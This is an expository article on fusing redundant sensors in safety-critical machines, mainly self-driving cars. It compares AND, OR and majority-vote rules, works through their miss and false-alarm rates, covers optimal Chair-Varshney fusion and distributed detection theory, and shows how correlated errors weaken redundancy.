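# AND, OR and majority rules for combining redundant sensors in safety-critical perception

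## Sensors, detection errors and the two basic rules

A machine that can injure people often uses several sensors to detect the same danger, and its designers have to decide in advance what it does when those sensors disagree. For example, they have to decide whether a car approaching a crossing at dusk should brake if its camera reports a pedestrian in the lane but its radar, which covers the same stretch of road, reports nothing.

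Suppose a car's camera detects a pedestrian at a crossing but its radar does not. Under the AND rule, the car brakes only if both sensors detect someone, so it would drive on and could hit and kill a real pedestrian. The OR rule lets either sensor trigger the brakes, so the car would stop, but if the camera had mistaken a poster for a person, it would risk a rear-end collision for no reason. Designers of aircraft, reactors, process plants and missile-warning systems face the same choice, and with three or more sensors they can also use a majority vote. In the car's case, a sensible choice depends largely on why the radar detected nothing.

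### What the sensors measure

A **camera** records visible light at fine resolution, including colour and texture, so it is good at telling a pedestrian from a signpost. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from geometry. Darkness degrades its images. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-looking sensors, also lists glare, low sun, condensation on the lens, raindrops and the loss of contrast in fog as problems.

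A **radar** transmits radio waves, in cars typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction and speed. It needs no light. Possenti and colleagues cite studies in which water and dust on the radome, the cover over the antenna, weakened the signal, so *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) is slightly too generous in listing radar as unaffected by weather. A bigger problem is that radar's resolution is low and its echo depends on the material. Metal returns a strong echo and wood is nearly transparent, according to *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems. Pedestrians reflect weakly, and radar is less sensitive to stationary objects. Radar can also produce objects that do not exist. An echo that bounces off a wall or a guardrail takes a longer path back, and the processing then places a "ghost" on empty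 road.

A **lidar** fires laser pulses and, in the most common design, times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Its distance measurements are accurate by day or night. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, and mud or ice on the window blocks them. A lidar detects dark surfaces poorly because they absorb the light, and mirror-like ones poorly because they reflect it away from the sensor. Pulses from another car's lidar can add false points.

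The radar's failure to detect anything at the crossing is weak evidence that the road is empty, because a pedestrian standing still is close to the worst case for a radar. If instead the radar had detected an obstacle while the camera showed bare asphalt in good daylight, a steel plate or a radar ghost would have been a likely explanation. A plain AND or OR rule doesn't account for which sensor detected the obstacle or under what conditions.

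### Channels, misses and false alarms

A **channel** is one sensor together with the processing that turns its data into a detection. The definition includes this processing because a neural network can fail to detect a child even in a perfect image.

A channel can be wrong in two ways. In a **miss**, or false negative, the channel does not report a real danger. In a **false alarm**, or false positive, it reports a danger that is not there. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which traces how perception errors lead to failures of the whole vehicle, says that the car may make an emergency stop after a false alarm and may fail to slow down when it should after a miss.

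Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from Intel, argues that a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a crash. Overlooking an object 50 metres off the side of the road, for example, would not change what the car does. This definition is reasonable, so a miss here means an unreported danger rather than an unreported object. It makes misses harder to count, however, because somebody has to decide which oversights were harmless. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, decline to discount apparently harmless camera frames when they estimate how much test data a car would need, because fatal accidents involving driver-assistance systems have started in situations a human would have thought non-critical.

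Most channels compute a confidence score and report a detection only if the score reaches a set level, called the **threshold**. If a network's confidence that a shape is a pedestrian is 0.6, it reports a pedestrian with a threshold of 0.5 but nothing with a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The threshold therefore sets each channel's trade-off between the two errors before the channels are combined.

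### AND, OR and counting votes

With two channels there are four possible situations.

| Camera | Radar | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| danger | danger | act | act |
| danger | no danger | do not act | act |
| no danger | danger | do not act | act |
| no danger | no danger | do not act | do not act |

The AND and OR rules give different results only in the two middle rows, where the channels disagree. In those rows, the AND rule misses a pedestrian who is there, and the OR rule raises a false alarm when there is none. In the top and bottom rows the channels agree, so both rules give the same result, even when both channels are wrong.

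With more channels it is easier to count. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if channel *i* reports the danger and 0 if it does not. A ***k*-out-of-*n* rule** acts when

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ ≥ *k*.

*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes the same family of *k*-out-of-*n* rules for networks of radio sensors. OR is the case *k* = 1 and AND is the case *k* = *n*. For a strict majority, *k* is half of *n*, rounded down, plus one. This means two votes out of three or three out of four, so a 2–2 tie does not trigger action. For two channels, AND is 2-out-of-2 and OR is 1-out-of-2, which engineers often write as 2oo2 and 1oo2.

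Counting votes gives every channel the same weight. Abdelkader and colleagues justify this on statistical grounds only where the channels are equally reliable and err independently; elsewhere they regard it as a choice made for simplicity. A camera and a radar are not equally reliable at detecting a pedestrian. Designers still count votes, and this has some merit because an inspector can check the rule in a four-line table.

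All these rules are forms of **late fusion**, in which each channel completes its own detection before a rule combines the results. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "late fusion" more broadly, to include a network that joins camera and radar features after separate encoders. In **learned fusion**, one neural network takes in data or features from several sensors before it detects anything, so there are no separate results for a rule to combine.

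### Which statement is the vote about?

If a car brakes only when both channels report danger, it keeps driving when either channel reports a clear road. By De Morgan's law, applying AND to "danger" is the same as applying OR to "clear". An engineer's statement that "we use AND" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether AND applies to "danger" or "clear".

The same reversal holds for any number of channels. A *k*-out-of-*n* rule on "danger" is an (*n* − *k* + 1)-out-of-*n* rule on "clear". If two of four channels are enough to stop a machine, three of the four must report "clear" for it to keep running. The reversal leaves a two-out-of-three majority vote unchanged. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the version that safety engineers use. A group of channels that is *k*-out-of-*n* for carrying out its protective function is (*n* − *k* + 1)-out-of-*n*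 for avoiding **spurious trips**, which are protective actions triggered by a fault or a false alarm.

This matters because people use the labels inconsistently. In the *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a trade magazine for refineries, "2oo2" means that both channels must call for the safety function before it starts, which is AND on "danger". Microchip's *System Design Approach* also describes a "2oo2", in which two identical subsystems each reach a decision and the circuit ANDs the two. But when a fault makes those decisions differ, the output goes to its safe condition. The circuit is ANDing permission to continue, so the machine stops if either subsystem doesn't give permission. Voted on "danger", that is OR, or 1-out-of-2. A designer who applied one document's meaning of "2oo2" to the other would therefore implement the wrong rule.

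Describing the rules by their wiring does not help much either, because sources use "parallel" differently. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* draws the 1-out-of-2 rule as two switches in series, either of which cuts the power when it opens. Yet the post also quotes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which describes the two channels as "connected in parallel" because either can do the job alone. PTQ uses "parallel" for 2-out-of-2, where current keeps flowing through one channel after the other has opened.

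Istec's *Explained*, a guide to the devices that shut down turbines and similar machines before they spin too fast, is clearer than most because it gives both labels. The same pair of units is 1oo2 for safety, since one working unit is enough to protect the machine, and 2oo2 for availability, since both must work for the machine to keep running. In reliability theory, a *k*-out-of-*n* system functions if and only if at least *k* of its components do, as Huseby and Dahl define it in *STK3405*, a University of Oslo course. That agrees with a vote on "danger" as long as "functions" means "responds to the danger". If it means "keeps running", the same pair is 2-out-of-2 instead of 1-out-of-2.

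From here on, a vote always means that a channel reports danger. Under the AND rule the machine acts only if every channel reports danger, while under the OR rule one channel is enough.

### Redundant and complementary sensors

Voting makes sense only among channels used to decide the same question. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* cites the roboticist Hugh Durrant-Whyte's distinction between redundant sources, which provide information about the same target, and complementary sources, which cover different parts of the scene, as two cameras with different fields of view do. Safety requires a stricter test, under which sensors are **redundant** if each can do the job alone and **complementary** if each does part of it. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), redundancy is valuable because cross-checking lets a robot tolerate noise spikes and dropouts in a single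 sensor.

A camera and a radar can be complementary or redundant, depending on the task. When the task is to measure how fast a pedestrian is walking, the camera detects the pedestrian and the radar measures the speed, so there is nothing to vote on. When the task is to detect whether something is in the lane, the two sensors are mostly redundant.

Partial redundancy between sensors causes a lot of trouble. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car's sensors as "complementary yet partially redundant". Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, coin the term "incomplete redundancy" in analysing sensors whose data only partly overlap and whose performance changes with the surroundings. For example, a camera and a lidar may each be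 able to detect a wooden pallet lying on the road, while a radar may get almost no echo from it. An AND rule on camera and radar could then leave the pallet unreported on a clear day, even with both sensors working perfectly, and diagnostics would find no fault.

Some designers try to make the redundancy complete. Weast proposes two subsystems, one of cameras and one of radar and lidar, each able to drive the car by itself. The second has two sensors but gives one answer, so it counts as a single channel in voting. Weast argues against merging all three sensors into one picture of the world, which may become unusable once there is mud on the lens. Gottschalk and colleagues consider a similar design, in which each subsystem can trigger the detection of another road user on its own, and they define system failure as all of the subsystems being wrong at the same time. Under an OR rule, that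 definition fits misses but not false alarms, because a single mistaken subsystem is enough to make the car brake. Weast's statement that both subsystems would have to fail at exactly the same time also holds only for misses.

### Safe states and needless stops

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the machine responds. A **safe state** is a condition the machine can enter at any time without creating a new danger. A metal press can simply stop, so a false alarm interrupts work but injures nobody. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, as cited in CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), defines the term more loosely as an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk".

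IEC 61508 counts a spurious trip as a safe failure, on the assumption that it leaves the equipment in its safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand accept that this is normally what happens, but they list harms that the assumption leaves out. Unneeded shutdowns strain components, the restart is itself a hazardous period, and operators lose confidence in a system that keeps tripping. They add that the protective action can itself be hazardous, as when an airbag goes off while the car is being driven, or a valve closes without cause on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel on an oil or gas installation.

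False emergency braking on a motorway can be dangerous, as a false airbag deployment can. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres every second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 50 metres before braking. If both cars brake equally hard, the following car needs 50 metres more than the lead car to stop, and a driver following 40 metres behind does not have enough room. Weast holds that false positives merely make for an uncomfortable ride "so long as other drivers are maintaining safe distances". But Weast also writes that human drivers "often follow too close" and could not be sure of avoiding the car in front if it braked at full force, so that condition often does not hold.

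TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that stopped on freeways before the impacts, reportedly with Tesla's driver-assistance system switched on. A stationary car in a live lane is just as likely to be hit whether a false alarm or something else made it stop.

Switching off does not solve the problem either, at least for a car without a driver. Cassel and colleagues point out that a driver-assistance system may switch off when a sensor fails, because the human can take over. This reasoning does not apply from level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, where the car does not rely on a human to step in.

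## How each rule changes misses and false alarms

Missing a pedestrian can kill someone, and so can braking for no reason on a motorway, so a designer needs to know how often each rule would cause each error. These rates are easy to calculate if the channels err independently, meaning that a miss by the camera doesn't change the chance that the radar misses the same danger, and a false alarm by one on a clear road doesn't change the chance of a false alarm by the other. Real channels often err together, as Gottschalk and colleagues found with neural networks, and the products below then underestimate how often they do.

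The example that runs through this section uses invented error rates, which describe no real product.

| Channel | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2% | 0.5% |
| Radar | 5% | 1% |
| Lidar | 3% | 1% |

The miss rate is a percentage of real dangers, and the false-alarm rate is a percentage of danger-free situations.

### Two channels

Write *m*₁ and *f*₁ for the camera's miss and false-alarm rates, and *m*₂ and *f*₂ for the radar's. Under the AND rule, the pair raises a false alarm only if both channels do so at once, which has probability

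*f*₁*f*₂ = 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

The pair detects a real danger only if both channels detect it, so its miss rate is

1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%.

The OR rule swaps the two formulas. The pair misses a danger only if both channels miss it, so the miss rate is *m*₁*m*₂ = 0.1%. A false alarm from either channel triggers the brakes, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) = 1.495%.

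Each rule therefore multiplies the two sensors' rates for one kind of error and nearly adds their rates for the other. The AND pair misses more dangers than the radar alone, although the radar is the worse of the two sensors. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, a note on identity tests such as fingerprints and voice recognition, derives the same formulas and reaches the general conclusion that combining two tests makes one error rate lower than the stronger test's and the other higher than the weaker test's.

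### Three or more channels

A two-out-of-three vote misses a danger when at least two channels miss it. Adding the probabilities for the three possible pairs counts the case where all three miss it three times, so two of those have to come off again:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *m*₁*m*₃ + *m*₂*m*₃ − 2*m*₁*m*₂*m*₃ = 0.304%.

The same formula with *f* in place of *m* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.0199%. The majority vote's miss and false-alarm rates are both far lower than those of the camera, which is the best single channel on both measures. Neither AND nor OR on two channels can improve both rates, but the majority vote needs a third sensor.

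*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how BMW assessed its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. In its deliberately simplified example, three sensors of different types miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters may still miss some pedestrians, so the paper estimates the miss rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. A majority vote would then miss about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing the complete car as a black box would take roughly 100,000 stops without a failure. This hundredfold reduction in testing depends entirely on the sensors' misses being independent, which Werling and colleagues assume only for "this first analysis".

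For *n* channels that all have the same error rates *m* and *f*, a *k*-out-of-*n* rule has

false-alarm rate = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *f*ⁱ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

miss rate = Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *m*)ⁱ *m*ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1.

Here *i* is the number of channels that report danger, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* channels out of *n*. If the channels differ, the probability of each of the 2ⁿ vote patterns has to be calculated separately.

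*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) applies these sums to four identical sensors, each with a 5% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate. The paper gives the result for two votes out of four, and the other rows follow from the same sums.

| Votes needed | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 (OR) | 0.0006% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.05% | 1.4% |
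| 3 of 4 | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 (AND) | 18.5% | 0.0006% |

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a false alarm requires at least *k* channels to err together, and a miss requires at least *n* − *k* + 1. Because these two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, raising one without lowering the other requires adding a channel. A single channel's error is enough to cause a false alarm under OR (*k* = 1) or a miss under AND (*k* = *n*). Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, cite a proof that both rules are suboptimal when the number of sensors is large.

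### Counts and costs

Percentages don't show how rare real dangers are. Suppose a car has to decide whether to brake in a million situations, and 100 of them contain a real danger.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2 | 5,000 |
| Radar alone | 5 | 9,999 |
| Camera AND radar | 6.9 | 50 |
| Camera OR radar | 0.1 | 14,949 |
| Two out of three, with lidar | 0.3 | 199 |

The OR rule's false-alarm rate of 1.495% applies to 999,900 empty situations, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the car's emergency stops would be for a real danger. Under the AND rule, about 65 in 100 stops would be for a real danger, but the car would fail to brake for seven of the 100 dangers.

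To choose between the rules, a designer has to say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let one miss cost as much as *C* false alarms. The total costs, counted in false alarms, are then

- 6.9*C* + 50 for AND,
- 2*C* + 5,000 for the camera alone,
- 0.1*C* + 14,949 for OR.

AND has the lowest expected loss when *C* is below about 1,010, the camera alone has the lowest from there to about 5,236, and OR has the lowest above that. The radar alone never has the lowest, because it produces more misses and more false alarms than the camera.

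In the middle range of *C*, the camera alone costs less than either AND or OR. A designer who compared only those two rules would miss this and switch from AND to OR at about *C* = 2,191. At *C* = 3,000, AND costs 20,750, OR costs 15,249 and the camera alone costs 11,000. The majority vote costs only 1,111, excluding the price of the lidar.

### The Chair-Varshney rule

The break-even points follow from a general result in Chair and Varshney's *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986), which gives the best way to combine yes-or-no votes from channels with known error rates. Their rule uses the **likelihood ratio** of each vote, which is how many times more probable the vote is when there is a danger than when there is none.

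The camera reports 98% of dangers and raises false alarms in 0.5% of empty situations, so its "danger" vote has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.005 = 196. Its "no danger" vote has a ratio of 0.02/0.995, about 1/50. For the radar, the ratios are 95 and about 1/20. With independent channels, the ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule becomes a weighted vote. The machine acts if

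Σ ln[(1 − *m*ᵢ)/*f*ᵢ] + Σ ln[*m*ᵢ/(1 − *f*ᵢ)] > ln[*P*₀/(*P*₁*C*)],

where the first sum covers the channels that report danger and the second covers those that do not. *P*₁ is the probability of a danger before any sensor reports, and *P*₀ is the probability that there is none. In the example, *P*₀/*P*₁ is 999,900/100 = 9,999. The car should therefore brake whenever *C* exceeds 9,999 divided by the combined likelihood ratio.

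| Camera | Radar | Combined likelihood ratio | Brake if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| danger | danger | 18,620 | 0.54 false alarms |
| danger | no danger | 9.90 | 1,010 false alarms |
| no danger | danger | 1.91 | 5,236 false alarms |
| no danger | no danger | 0.00102 | 9.8 million false alarms |

The two middle rows contain the break-even points. If *C* is below 1,010, the car should brake only when both sensors report danger (the top row), which is the AND rule. Between 1,010 and 5,236, it should also brake when only the camera reports danger, so the radar's report doesn't affect the decision. Above 5,236, a report from either sensor is enough, which is the OR rule. The last row shows that if a miss were bad enough, the car should brake even when both sensors report an empty road. It should not be driving in that case, because it would brake whatever the sensors reported.

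Counting situations gives the same answer. Only the camera reports danger in about 4,954 of the million situations, and the danger is real in 4.9 of those. Braking in all of them causes 1,010 false alarms for each miss it avoids.

With the lidar added, when the two weakest sensors, the radar and lidar, vote to brake and the camera does not, the combined ratio is 185. When only the camera, the strongest sensor, votes to brake, the ratio is just 0.30. The plain two-out-of-three vote is therefore the best way to combine these three votes if a miss is between about 54 and 33,300 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the sensors differ in quality. Above 33,300, the camera should be able to trigger the brakes alone, while the radar and lidar should still have to agree.

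According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the rule needs the sensors' error rates, the prior probabilities and the costs. Some users have at least part of this information. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), for instance, uses the rule to combine several algorithms that look for sepsis in newborns. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to channels whose errors are correlated, but then a designer has to know the correlations as well.

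For a car, the error rates are the hardest part because they change with the situation. Suppose the radar misses 60% of pedestrians who are standing still, but only 5% of dangers overall. For a standing pedestrian, its "no danger" vote then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which is hardly evidence. If the camera reports a standing pedestrian and the radar does not, the car should brake if a miss is more than 84 times as bad as a false alarm. With the average error rates, that threshold would be 1,010 times.

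### When a second sensor makes things worse

Daugman shows that more information can hurt if a fixed rule forces the machine to act on it. An identity test can make a false accept, which lets an impostor through and corresponds to a false alarm, or a false reject, which turns away the right person and corresponds to a miss. In Daugman's example, a strong test makes each kind of error once in 1,000 tries, and a weak one makes each kind once in 100.

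In 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. Under the OR rule, which accepts anyone who passes either test, the combination makes 1,099 false accepts and 1 false reject. Under the AND rule, it makes 1 false accept and 1,099 false rejects. Both rules make 1,100 errors in total, 5.5 times as many as the strong test alone.

A pass on the strong test has a likelihood ratio of 999 and a fail on the weak one has a ratio of 1/99, so together they still favour the genuine user by about ten to one. If impostors and genuine users are equally common and both errors are equally serious, the weak test's result should never change the strong test's decision. It does under AND when the weak test fails someone the strong test passed, and under OR when it passes someone the strong test failed.

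Daugman's conclusion that a strong test is "better alone" depends on weighting false rejects and false accepts equally. If a false reject counts as more than about ten false accepts, the OR combination is better than the strong test. Similarly, with the camera and radar, the camera alone is best only for a middle range of such weightings. In most safety applications a miss is far worse than a false alarm, which favors OR, but dangers are also far rarer than empty road, which favors AND.

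Thomopoulos and colleagues prove that combining fixed yes-or-no votes from two identical, independent sensors cannot give more detections than one sensor at the same false-alarm rate. AND gives fewer false alarms than one sensor and OR gives more, so matching the single sensor's rate requires a mixture of the two rules, such as tossing a coin whenever the sensors disagree. This is equivalent to using one sensor chosen at random. They also prove that voting among three or more sensors does improve on a single sensor.

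### Moving the thresholds

All this assumes that each channel keeps the threshold it used alone. Daugman recommends moving the weaker test's threshold before combining the two. For the OR rule, Daugman requires the weaker test's false-accept rate to be less than twice the stronger test's error rate. That limit is too loose to guarantee fewer total errors. A weaker test with a false-accept rate of 0.15% would meet it, but the combination would make about 250 false accepts, while the stronger test alone would make 200 errors of both kinds combined. To reduce total errors, the weaker test's false-accept rate must be slightly below the stronger test's, at about 0.1%, by Daugman's formulas.

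A **receiver operating characteristic** (ROC) curve plots the share of dangers a channel detects against its false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. Thomopoulos and colleagues model a sensor's reading as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no danger and on 3.29 when there is. A threshold halfway between the two centres gives 5% misses and 5% false alarms. Lowering it until false alarms reach 10% cuts misses to 2.2%, and raising it until false alarms fall to 1% increases misses to 16.8%.

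The Neyman-Pearson approach fixes one error rate and minimises the other, so it does not require a numerical value for the harm of a miss. For two such sensors allowed a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, it gives the following results in this model.

| Arrangement | False alarms per sensor | False alarms overall | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 16.8% |
| Two sensors, AND | 10% | 1% | 4.4% |
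| Two sensors, OR | 0.5% | 1% | 5.6% |

Under AND, each sensor can have a false-alarm rate of 10%, because the other sensor will reject nine out of ten of its false alarms. Its threshold can therefore be much lower, so it misses very few dangers. OR passes on every false alarm, so its sensors need higher thresholds. If the designer had left both sensors at 1% false alarms and joined them with AND, the pair would have missed 30.7% of dangers.

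In the table, AND misses fewer dangers than OR, whereas with fixed thresholds it misses more. Which rule is better depends on which error the designer limits. If misses are limited to 1% instead, OR is better because the model is symmetric, with 4.4% false alarms against 5.6% for AND. An outsider who knows that a system uses AND can therefore infer little about how often it misses dangers without also knowing the thresholds.

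Daugman describes an iris recognition system that compares two patterns bit by bit and declares a match if few enough bits differ. When both eyes have to match, the system can tolerate differences in as many as 38% of the bits. This greatly reduces false rejects, while false accepts remain extremely improbable.

### What the theory of distributed detection proves

The thresholds and the combining rule affect one another, so they must be chosen together to get the best design. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, were the first to study this problem for sensors that each make their own decision. They considered two sensors and two possible states of the world, with a penalty that depends on both sensors' decisions. They showed that if the observations are independent, each sensor should compare the likelihood ratio of its own observation with a threshold.

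Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* extends the proof to any number of sensors and a final combining rule. The argument holds everything fixed except one sensor. Because the observations are independent, the other sensors affect this one only through a few constants: the expected loss from each report it might send, when there is a danger and when there is not. The expected losses from reporting "danger" and "no danger" are therefore straight lines when plotted against the likelihood ratio. If the lines differ, they cross at most once, and the crossing point is the threshold.

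The proof gives the form of the best design but not the threshold values. Each threshold depends on the constants, which depend on all the other thresholds, so a designer has to solve a set of coupled equations. A solution guarantees that changing any one sensor's threshold alone will not help, but changing two at once still might. The designer also has to repeat the work for every sensible combining rule, meaning every rule under which an extra "danger" vote never cancels an action. Viswanathan and Varshney report 168 such rules for four sensors and 7,581 for five.

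Identical sensors don't always need identical thresholds. Tenney and Sandell found a counterexample in which the penalty for both sensors being wrong is so large that the thresholds should be set to avoid shared mistakes. Tsitsiklis calls that cost function somewhat artificial, and *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives another example whose cost function simply counts errors.

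The example, restated in terms of dangers, has two identical sensors whose readings can be low, middle or high. On an empty road, a reading is low with probability 4/5, middle with probability 1/5 and never high. When there is a danger, all three readings are equally likely. Danger and empty road are equally common, and the OR rule combines the sensors' reports. If both sensors report danger only on a high reading, the pair is wrong 22.2% of the time. If both report danger on a middle or high reading, the pair is wrong 23.6% of the time. In the best arrangement, one sensor reports danger only on a high reading and the other on a middle or high reading, and the pair is wrong 21.1% of the time.

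The gain from giving identical sensors different thresholds is small. Tsitsiklis proves that with two possible states and yes-or-no reports, identical thresholds become optimal as the number of sensors grows. In numerical experiments with fewer sensors, identical thresholds often performed as well or nearly as well. When identical sensors also share a threshold, the best combining rule is a *k*-out-of-*n* vote. For a camera and a radar, the theory supports only the general method. If the sensors are not independent, the problem is computationally intractable even with two of them, and a simple threshold on each sensor's likelihood ratio may no longer be the best test.

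### What a yes or no leaves out

A camera's vote is the same whether its confidence is close to certainty or barely reaches the threshold. The Chair-Varshney rule is optimal only for the information that remains in the votes, as Abdelkader and colleagues point out, and it cannot recover what the channels discarded before voting.

In the two-sensor model above, the best alternative to voting is to add the two readings and compare the total with one threshold. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, this misses 1.0% of dangers, compared with 4.4% for AND and 5.6% for OR. Adding the readings can detect a danger when both are moderately high but neither reaches the threshold used under OR. It can also detect a danger when one reading is very high and the other is slightly low, even though the low reading would prevent an alarm under AND.

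Thomopoulos and colleagues measured how much of this loss four sensors could recover if each added one bit to its vote, indicating whether its reading was within 20% of the threshold.

| What the four sensors send | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| Votes with one confidence bit | 0.02% | 0.13% |
| Full readings | 0.02% | 0.1% |

A single bit of confidence information recovers nearly the whole difference. With it, two identical sensors can also outperform one. The model assumes perfectly known bell curves, so real sensors may gain less.

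NIST, the US standards institute, cites an experiment on real data in which Kittler and colleagues combined front-view faces, profile faces and voices from 37 people. Adding up the probabilities from the separate classifiers worked better than a majority vote or taking the lowest, highest or median probability. For a yes-or-no question with one common threshold, taking the lowest probability is the same as AND, because the lowest reaches the threshold only if all of them do. Taking the highest is the same as OR, and with three channels, taking the median is the same as a two-out-of-three vote.

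In wireless sensor networks, the usual argument for combining bare votes instead of scores is that votes save bandwidth and energy. In a car, a stronger reason is that a neural network's confidence score may not be a true probability. If pedestrians are present in only 70% of the cases where the camera's network computes a confidence of 0.9, adding that score to the radar's gives the camera too much weight. Engineers can correct this by checking scores against known outcomes, which is called calibration, but the correction also has to hold in fog and at night. Abdelkader and colleagues still list calibration among the open research problems. Voting needs reliable error rates at only one threshold per channel, and these are easier to measure than the true probability for every possible score.

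## When sensors make the same mistake at the same time

So far the camera and the radar have erred independently. On a real road, a downpour can degrade both at once, and they then miss the same pedestrian more often than the product of their miss rates predicts. **Error correlation**, written ρ, measures this excess. For two channels with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both err is

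*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With ρ = 0, only the product of the error rates remains. A correlation of ρ = 1 means that the channels always err together, which is possible only if they have the same error rate. The camera in the example misses 2% of dangers and the radar 5%, so the correlation between their misses cannot exceed about 0.62. It reaches that value when the radar misses everything the camera misses.

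Even a much weaker correlation makes shared errors much more common. At ρ = 0.1, the radar misses about 20% of the dangers that the camera misses, compared with 5% of all dangers. The table assumes the same correlation for every pair of sensors and for both kinds of error.

| Rule and error | Independent | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera OR radar, misses | 0.1% | 0.405% |
| Camera OR radar, false alarms | 1.495% | 1.425% |
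| Camera AND radar, misses | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Camera AND radar, false alarms | 0.005% | 0.075% |
| Two out of three, misses | 0.30% | 0.63% to 1.23% |
| Two out of three, false alarms | 0.02% | 0.11% to 0.26% |

Correlation between sensors' errors raises the OR rule's miss rate about fourfold, because that rule misses only when all the sensors miss. It raises the AND rule's false-alarm rate about fifteenfold, because that rule gives a false alarm only when all the sensors do. These are the errors that each rule is meant to suppress. The OR rule's false alarms and the AND rule's misses become slightly less common, because overlapping mistakes affect fewer situations.

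With correlated errors, the majority vote misses more dangers and raises more false alarms. Its results are ranges because the correlations between pairs of sensors don't determine how often all three err at once. Even at the worst end of both ranges, it still does better than the camera alone, which misses 2% of dangers and raises false alarms in 0.5% of empty situations.

In the million situations of the earlier example, the AND rule now causes about 750 false alarms instead of 50, and about 11 in 100 of its emergency stops are for a real danger, down from 65. The second sensor is also less useful, because the camera alone is now the best of the three options when one miss is as bad as about 925 to 5,800 false alarms, compared with 1,010 to 5,236 before.

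In this example, correlation increases joint false alarms by a larger factor than joint misses because false alarms are rarer. For small error rates, it multiplies the probability of a joint error by roughly 1 + ρ/√(*p*₁*p*₂), so the same ρ has a larger effect on better sensors. If both sensors have the same small error rate *p*, they err together with a probability of about *p*² + ρ*p*. When ρ is much larger than *p*, the second term dominates, and adding the second sensor divides the error rate by only about 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, that is a factor of about 100, however small *p* is.

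### Why testers want independent sensors

Proving that a complete car is safe by driving it takes an impractical amount of time. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the fatality rate of human driving at about one per million hours. They assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. Recording a billion hours of driving would require following 3.3 million cars for a year. Even then, a car twice as dangerous as the target would have a 14% chance of completing those hours without a fatal accident. For 95% confidence that a car meets the target, it would need to drive about three billion hours without one.

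Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye propose three subsystems, engineered by different teams around different technologies. A majority vote would decide whether a situation is dangerous. The subsystems need not be perfectly independent, but the rate at which any two make the same kind of error together must be at most *c* times the product of their individual error rates.

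Suppose each subsystem has a miss rate of at most *p* and a false-alarm rate of at most *p*. Each of the three possible pairs misses a danger together with a probability of at most *cp*², so the vote's miss rate is at most 3*cp*². The same argument limits false alarms to 3*cp*², and the probability of either error is then at most

6*cp*².

With *c* = 1, a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires each subsystem to have error rates of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ (roughly one error in 77,000). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem separately on roughly 10⁵ examples can replace testing on 10⁹.

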